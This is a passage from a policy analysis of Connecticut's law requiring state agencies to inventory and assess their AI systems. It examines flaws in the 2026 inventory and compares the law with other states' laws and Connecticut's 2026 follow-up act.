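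The page has errors. One row lists a product called "BMW Helix" from the vendor BMC, and another lists "Vinod" from "Vynod" instead of the video tool Vyond. The row for the state's special education data system lacks a vendor, so every later value is one column too far left. As a result, the system appears to make decisions and to have no entry for an assessment. Several descriptions don't mention AI, including one for software that phones on-call staff when a criminal justice database has a serious fault.

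### Twenty-seven systems that supposedly do not inform decisions

All 28 systems are marked "Yes" for impact assessment once the misplaced row is corrected. Only CrowdStrike, a security tool that detects cyberattacks, is marked "Yes" for decision-making. The Act's question is broader than that heading because it also covers systems that only inform or materially support a "conclusion, decision or judgment". Several of the 27 systems marked "No" appear to do this, based on their descriptions.

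| System and agency | What it does | What it appears to inform |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search, Department of Labor | Searches a data warehouse for "possible" unemployment insurance claims | Which claims staff look into |
| Kelmar Fraud Index, Treasurer's office | Compares data from claim submissions to find fraud | Whether staff question a claim |
| Automated test scoring, Department of Education | Scores students' written answers on optional interim tests | The score, which a teacher may accept or override |
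| Pyrra, Secretary of the State | Finds possible election misinformation on social media | Whether officials act, after two people review each item |
| Diligent, DAS | Picks out unusual records for auditors | Which records they investigate |

The scoring engine is the clearest case. A score is a judgment about a student's answer, and a teacher who accepts the score has used the engine to make that judgment. The answer is still "Yes" even though the teacher can override the score, which is a safeguard.

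Agencies seem to have answered a narrower question, whether the software decides by itself. Indeed proposed a similar "final decision" limit in 2023, but the legislature did not adopt it. The framework may have contributed by shortening the Act's phrase to "a decision". But it keeps the words "inform, or materially support", so the answers are hard to defend even under the framework. Because nearly every answer in the column is "No", residents can't use it to find the systems they would most want to find.

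### One entry from intake to publication

The Department of Labor's search tool shows how much information the public list can leave out. Under the framework, the department should have told BITS the tool's purpose, its role in decisions and whether it had undergone an assessment. It should then have assessed the tool against the state's principles and given it a risk tier. One of the prompts is whether a system will help make decisions that affect residents' lives. If the tool flags people's benefit claims for investigation, the answer is yes, and a mistake could delay money someone needs for rent.

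The public entry gives the product's name, the vendor (Microsoft), the department and a one-sentence description of a search of the "Integrity data warehouse" to "identify possible UI Claims" (unemployment insurance claims). The description seems to be missing a word. The warehouse's name suggests, but does not confirm, that the tool looks for fraudulent or improper claims. The last two columns are "No" and "Yes".

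A resident can therefore learn from the entry that the tool exists and which office to ask about it, but not what makes it flag a claim, how many claims it has flagged, what staff do next or how often it is wrong. The entry also omits the risk tier, the start date, the assessor's name and any comparison of error rates between groups.

The resident is still better off than the Yale clinic was. They could request the intake form, the impact assessment and the yearly reassessments by name, and under the framework, agencies are to keep assessment records for as long as they use the system. The department could claim an exemption for some of the material, but replying that it had no assessment would contradict its own entry in the inventory.

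### The systems in the Yale study

The May 2026 inventory lists none of the three kinds of software that the Yale clinic asked about. The Department of Children and Families has no entry under its own name, but this does not suggest that it broke the law, because its contract for the child-risk tool ended in 2019. The Department of Education listed only the special education system and the test scorer. It may have left out the Hartford lottery because it does not regard the matching procedure as AI.

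DAS has an entry for audit software but none for hiring. It may have stopped using the hiring algorithms, or it may not count them as AI either. The list that came out of the debate omits school places and state jobs, the two subjects that did most to start it and may still involve state software. The state does not appear to have explained either omission.

### From public list to list of approved uses

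The state now also uses the inventory to screen new uses of AI. The State of Connecticut's *Considering AI for Your Agency?* tells employees to check the inventory before proposing a new use. If it already lists the same or a substantially similar use, they may go ahead within the approved limits. Otherwise, they submit an intake request. The state approves particular uses rather than whole products. For example, employees may use ChatGPT only with publicly available data.

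This saves agencies from repeating paperwork for the same writing assistant, and it gives employees a reason to read the list. But the Act requires the agency that implements a system to have performed an impact assessment, and a second agency that relies on the first one's approval may not have done so. A missing assessment hardly matters for a spelling checker, but it matters for a fraud detector, which could be accurate for one agency's claimants and unfair to another's.

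The public entries also contain too little detail to guide employees safely. The entry for ChatGPT describes a small pilot of a writing aid but omits that its use is limited to public data. Employees can find more detail on an internal site that residents cannot access.

The Act requires a list of systems in use, but the State of Connecticut's *AI in Connecticut State Government* describes the inventory as covering approved tools. The inventory could therefore omit tools that agencies adopted without approval, which the public should know about. Listing only approved tools would also help explain why every system has a "Yes" for assessment, because a system normally has to pass review to be listed.

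The meaning of that "Yes" is uncertain. The state requires its detailed questionnaire only for higher-risk or more complex uses, so the assessment of a low-risk tool may be little more than the intake form. That could satisfy the Act, which does not prescribe what an assessment must contain. The column also omits the Act's wording about assessment before implementation. All agencies use Microsoft Office 365, and almost certainly did before February 2024, so the "Yes" for it probably refers to a later review.

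### The courts and outside scrutiny

The Judicial Department has evidently written the AI policies the Act requires, because the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, includes them in its collection. No public copy of the department's own inventory has been found. The department may still have complied with the law, since legislative analysts assumed in 2023 that the courts had no AI systems, and an empty inventory would be easy to overlook.

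In June 2026 the state's judges adopted a rule requiring people who file court papers to verify citations and evidence produced by generative AI, as Mealey's reported in *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Breaking the rule can lead to sanctions that end a case. The rule applies to lawyers and people who represent themselves, but it does not require the courts to disclose what software they use.

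Outside checks on the executive branch are also hard to find. The state's auditors are not known to have made a finding on whether agencies have complied with the Act, and no impact assessment has been published for any of the 28 systems. There is also no public record of the state refusing or withdrawing a system because of discrimination, though it may have refused some privately, and some agencies may have dropped weak proposals after talking to BITS. Press coverage has mostly relayed officials' descriptions of the policy, and no news organization seems to have checked the answers in the inventory against the systems themselves.

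## How the law compares with other states' laws and Connecticut's later ones

Vermont had an inventory law a year before Connecticut, although Mahdavi and Ferguson described Connecticut as the first state "to cross the finish line" in regulating its own use of AI. Vermont's *Automated decision system; State procurement; inventory*, in force since July 1, 2022, requires the state's Agency of Digital Services to list every automated decision system that state government develops, uses or buys. The General Assembly also told the agency's AI division to propose a code of ethics and to check the inventory for systems that affect residents' legal rights.

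Vermont does not require an assessment before an agency starts using a system. Connecticut's ban on agencies using unassessed AI appears to have been the first of its kind.

| | Connecticut (2023 Act) | Vermont (2022 law) | California (2023 law) | New York (2024 policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | Automated decision systems, AI or not | Automated systems that assist or replace decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | AI that directly affects the public |
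| Who compiles the list | DAS | Agency of Digital Services | Department of Technology, from a survey of agencies | Office of Information Technology Services, from agencies' reports |
| What the list contains | Name, vendor, uses, role in decisions, whether assessed first | Also data inputs, bias testing, data sharing and costs | Decisions affected, benefits, alternatives, safeguards, types of data | Names and uses, minus tools withheld for privacy or safety |
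| Assessment before use | Required | Not required | Not required | Agencies assess risks, largely on their own |
| If a system fails | Agency may not deploy it if its head determines it will discriminate; no penalty | No consequence | No consequence | Left to the agency |

### Vermont's wider net

Vermont's definition covers any algorithm that uses data to make or support a government decision, so it would almost certainly include software like the Hartford school lottery. The Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage* (2022) asked legislators to limit the inventory to AI, because the definition also covered spreadsheets and personal productivity tools that posed minimal risk. The legislature had not changed the section's 2022 wording by the end of the 2026 session.

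The agency has narrowed the list somewhat on its own. It calls the list an AI inventory, and in 2022 it left out "commodity" products such as spam filters, as Connecticut later did. The Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists 26 systems, close to Connecticut's 28, but the agency itself classifies a few of them as not AI. One of these is GenTax, a "rules-based" program that scores tax returns for fraud risk. The state holds the returns it flags for later processing. A delayed refund affects the taxpayer the same way whether fixed rules or machine learning caused the delay, but a Connecticut agency could decide that the same program was not AI and leave it off the list.

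Vermont's inventory also lists GenTax as never tested for bias. At least 12 of the 26 entries have the same answer, and another four are marked "Unknown". The lack of testing matters for a fraud score, but hardly at all for software that photographs traffic signs. Connecticut's inventory looks better because every row has a "Yes" for assessment, but it is less informative than Vermont's, which shows where testing is missing or unknown.

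Vermont's law does not require anyone to fill those gaps. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.752* (2026) would have added termination to the inventory section and required the agency to report each time it asked for a system to be shut down, but the legislature ended its session without changing the section.

Both states have had trouble recording whether software makes decisions. In 2022 Vermont answered "Yes" for all 11 systems on its first list, reasoning that every AI system makes some level of decision. Connecticut answered "No" for 27 of 28, so neither state's answers help a reader find the systems that matter. Vermont also records, more usefully, whether software makes a final decision or supports a person's. GenTax supports a decision, for example, whereas the state's login software decides by itself when to ask for a second proof of identity.

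### California's inventory went from zero to six

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed four months after Connecticut's Act, requires a yearly inventory of high-risk systems only. The first report under the law, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), found none. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the second report, in June 2026, found six in use, including some the state had failed to report the year before.

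The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes a survey of 182 agencies. The department excused seven, and the other 175 responded. Only four agencies reported a high-risk system. Three of the six systems in use belong to the prison and parole department. The others are an exam-monitoring tool and an AI-writing detector at California State University, and software that looks for fraud in unemployment claims.

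The prison tools seem to fit any sensible definition of high risk. One of them, the California Static Risk Assessment, uses a person's age, gender and criminal record to predict whether police will arrest them for a felony within three years of release. People who score 5, the highest level, cannot join the state's community reentry programs and get "High Control" supervision on parole. The first report listed no high-risk systems because of how agencies had read the definition.

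The department gives guidance, but each agency still decides whether its system counts as high-risk, and six agencies that first reported high-risk systems for 2025 later withdrew those reports. Some may have been right to withdraw them. But one of the department's follow-up questions was whether a system produced a simple output for immediate decisions or a more complex one that fed into a longer review. The statute covers systems that merely "assist" a decision, so treating systems that feed into a longer review as lower risk would introduce much of the "final decision" limit that Indeed proposed in Connecticut.

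For the systems it does list, California publishes far more than Connecticut does in its 28 entries. It explains what goes into the risk score and what a score of 5 leads to. It also explains that the prison department cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history.

The two states also seem to have given opposite answers on whether their tools affect decisions about people. California's labor agency reported its fraud detector as high-risk because it materially affected people's access to unemployment benefits. Connecticut answered "No" on decision-making for the claims search at its Department of Labor. If the search works as its description suggests, California's answer is better.

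An opinion piece in CalMatters (2026) argues that laws like California's fail even to tell the public what the government is doing. Its authors had filed a records request for the data behind the first report. The first year supports their argument, but the second weakens it somewhat because the state corrected itself. It did so only after outsiders pressed it, however, and four reporting agencies out of 182 is still a suspiciously low number.

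### New York's missing systems

New York's Office of Information Technology Services issued an AI policy in 2024, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a separate statute, the LOADinG Act, late that year. The policy led to the first inventory, published on December 30, 2025. Zou (2026) reported in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies disclosed AI that could directly affect the public, listing 19 programs in total.

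Zou compared the list with other public records and found large omissions. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed tools for checking documents and translating forms but not the facial recognition it has used against fraud since 2010. The state's homeland security agency listed Dataminr, which monitors for threats, but the State Police, who also use it, did not appear on the list. Chatbots used by at least seven county social services departments were also missing.

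There are several possible reasons. The policy leaves out "back-office or purely internal" tools, and agencies can ask to withhold a system for privacy or safety. Nobody outside the state government knows how many agencies have asked. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that agencies could reasonably disagree about whether software that flags cases for investigation affects the public. The State Comptroller had warned in April 2025 that the inventory would miss some uses because agencies had inadequate guidance and no training.

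The state updated the policy in June 2026 and weakened it in two ways. The reporting duty now applies to "state agencies" instead of "state entities", and some agencies no longer have to assess risks jointly with the technology office. The LOADinG Act may not add much for the public, because it lets the state redact details from the published inventory. Its sponsor, state Sen. Kristen Gonzalez, blamed Hochul for weakening the original transparency provisions.

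### Broad definitions against narrow ones

Connecticut's approach clutters a list meant to expose discrimination with tools like Grammarly and Canva. A list limited to high-risk systems leaves these tools out, which gives officials time to describe each system properly.

Under a high-risk definition, an agency has to answer the hardest question, whether a system is high-risk, before anyone else knows the system exists. If the agency wrongly decides that it isn't, it leaves the system out of the inventory. Connecticut agencies probably made the same kind of mistake when they marked fraud and test-scoring tools as playing no part in decisions. Outsiders can spot that error because the tools are still listed with a name and description, whereas California's first report gave them nothing to check.

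Connecticut's definition has a different gap, since it may miss important software that is not AI. California's prison risk score, for example, is built from a fixed set of facts about someone's record, so it could be just a formula. A Connecticut agency could plausibly leave such a tool out of its inventory, even though it affects people far more than a writing assistant does.

A better law would probably combine the two approaches by requiring a short entry for every automated system used in making a decision, whether or not it is AI, and a California-style description of those with serious effects. Vermont's statute comes closest to that coverage. None of these states has an outside check on what agencies leave out, and the results so far suggest that such a check matters at least as much as the definition.

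### Stronger duties in Maryland and Texas

Maryland's Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024 also uses a high-risk category, and it requires agencies to assess their high-risk systems as well as inventory them. Agencies may not buy or deploy a new high-risk system that violates the policies of the state's technology department. This makes an outside office's policies legally binding on each purchase, which Connecticut did not clearly do until 2026.

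The version of Texas's SB 1964 that a House committee reported in May 2025 went furthest in setting consequences for violations. According to the Texas Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025), that version required agencies and their vendors to disclose public-facing AI systems and to assess their systems twice a year. A vendor that did not fix a violation within about a month of being notified could lose its contract, and one with several voided contracts could lose the right to sell to the state. The attorney general would run a web page for complaints. The bill also gave duties to local governments, whereas Connecticut's Act does not cover towns.

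The bill became law later that year. Analysts had estimated that the committee's version would cost about $7.3 million over two years and require ten new staff. More than half of the money was for technology, mostly a program for testing AI products before deployment. Connecticut's legislature rejected a $3.6 million version of its own bill and passed one that analysts estimated would cost $100,000. The two laws' requirements differ partly because of what each legislature was willing to fund.

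### Oklahoma's attempt to follow Connecticut

The Act's influence is clearest in the Oklahoma Legislature's *HB3828* (2024), a bill that failed. Like Connecticut's Act, it combined an AI inventory with procedures for using AI, and it named one central office for state agencies and another for the courts. This arrangement is unusual, and the duties in the two texts match closely.

The Oklahoma House passed the bill on March 13, 2024. Plural Policy's *HB 3828* (2024) records that a Senate committee approved an amended version on April 4, and that the bill then went to the Appropriations Committee with its enacting clause struck. A bill cannot become law without that clause, but Oklahoma legislators often remove it to keep a bill open for negotiation, so its removal did not by itself kill the bill. The bill died in Appropriations, a budget committee, which suggests that money was a problem,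 though the legislative record gives no reason.

### Connecticut turns to private companies

The Act's working group was due to report in February 2024, and its work contributed to Senator Maroney's next bill, SB 2 of 2024. The bill would have required private developers and users of high-risk AI to guard against discrimination. The Senate passed it, but the House never voted on it because Governor Lamont was opposed. He worried about Connecticut regulating the industry before other states did.

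Maroney tried again in 2025 with another SB 2. It also passed the Senate and then failed after Lamont threatened a veto over its effect on innovation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Lamont had readily signed the 2023 Act, which regulated only the state itself, but he objected to putting a broad set of duties on companies.

The bill that succeeded, SB 5 of 2026, dropped the single framework for high-risk AI in favor of narrower rules on subjects such as hiring software, AI companions and whistleblowers at AI companies. Lamont, Maroney and Attorney General William Tong wrote it together, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). CBIA, the state's main business association, still complained of costly new obligations for employers in *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026),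 after the Senate approved the bill 32–4.

SB 5 became Public Act 26-15. Lamont also signed SB 4, which creates a registry of data brokers and amends the state's consumer privacy law. SB 4 could affect agencies indirectly, because the 2023 Act requires state contractors to promise to follow the applicable parts of the consumer privacy law. Parts of the new AI and privacy legislation took effect on October 1 (Lockhart, 2026, *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1*).

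### What the 2026 act changes for agencies

Legislators added the provisions on state agencies to SB 5 late. A separate bill on workplace software, SB 435, had contained sections on the same subjects. The Connecticut Office of Fiscal Analysis estimated in *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026) that those sections would cost $514,840 a year, for two more analysts at DAS, changes to the state's technology and ongoing bias assessments. In 2023 the same office had assumed that DAS could start compiling the inventory and assessing systems at no cost.

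DAS commissioner Michelle Gilman told legislators that the department had "significant concerns" about one of the sections, according to a committee report from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). LegiPlex's *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00435* (2026) dates the last step for SB 435 to April 17. Within days, the Senate added an inventory section and a section on agencies' use of AI to SB 5. The inventory section calls for information only "to the extent practicable", which may have been a concession to DAS.

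The section on agencies' use of AI is the more important of the two. Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) requires agencies to follow standards from OPM and DAS whenever they buy AI, use it to help deliver public assistance, or use it where it will materially affect people's rights, safety or welfare. Until October, much of OPM's framework was policy that OPM could change or agencies could treat as guidance. The statute now requires agencies to comply with the framework, although there is still no penalty if they don't.

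The new section also applies more broadly, covering the legislature, the courts, public universities and contractors acting for an agency. This could be awkward because two executive offices now set standards for judges and legislators, whereas the 2023 Act let the courts write their own.

The same section newly requires agencies to post impact assessments before deployment. A bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly says the assessments will go on the DAS website, but the enacted text says they go on each agency's own site, so residents may have to look in dozens of places. The section mentions redacting only personally identifiable information, not trade secrets, which were the agencies' main reason for refusing the Yale clinic's requests. An agency could still claim the trade-secret exemption or leave sensitive details out of the assessment, but a requester would have a decent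 argument from the text that the rest should be public.

The section has a potentially large exception for any cybersecurity tool, data analytics tool or system in which AI is "incidental and not determinative". If the quoted phrase limits all three items, the exception is fairly narrow. If it limits only "system", every data analytics tool is exempt, which could include the Department of Labor's claims search and the Treasurer's fraud index. The first reading makes more sense, because a section about public benefits would do little good if it did not cover the software that flags benefit claims. Even under that reading, an agency could argue that a score is "not determinative" whenever an employee makes the final decision. The 2023 Act would still require the agency to assess a new AI tool, but the agency would not have to post the assessment.

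The state has also begun to set terms for its contractors' use of AI. In September 2026, Comptroller Sean Scanlon announced AI rules for insurers that run state employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). These rules are separate from the Act and concern the insurers' software more than the state's.

Public Act 26-15 set up another working group, with 16 voting members. Six seats go to people from AI companies, businesses that use AI, or related industries and their associations, and two go to labor organizations, which had no reserved seats on the 2023 group. As in 2023, no seats are reserved for civil rights groups. The group must recommend how the state should collect agencies' AI plans and judge them against best practices, and whether to create a permanent AI council. It must also review the state's protections for trade secrets,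 an issue SB 1103 did not address. Its report is due on February 1, 2027.
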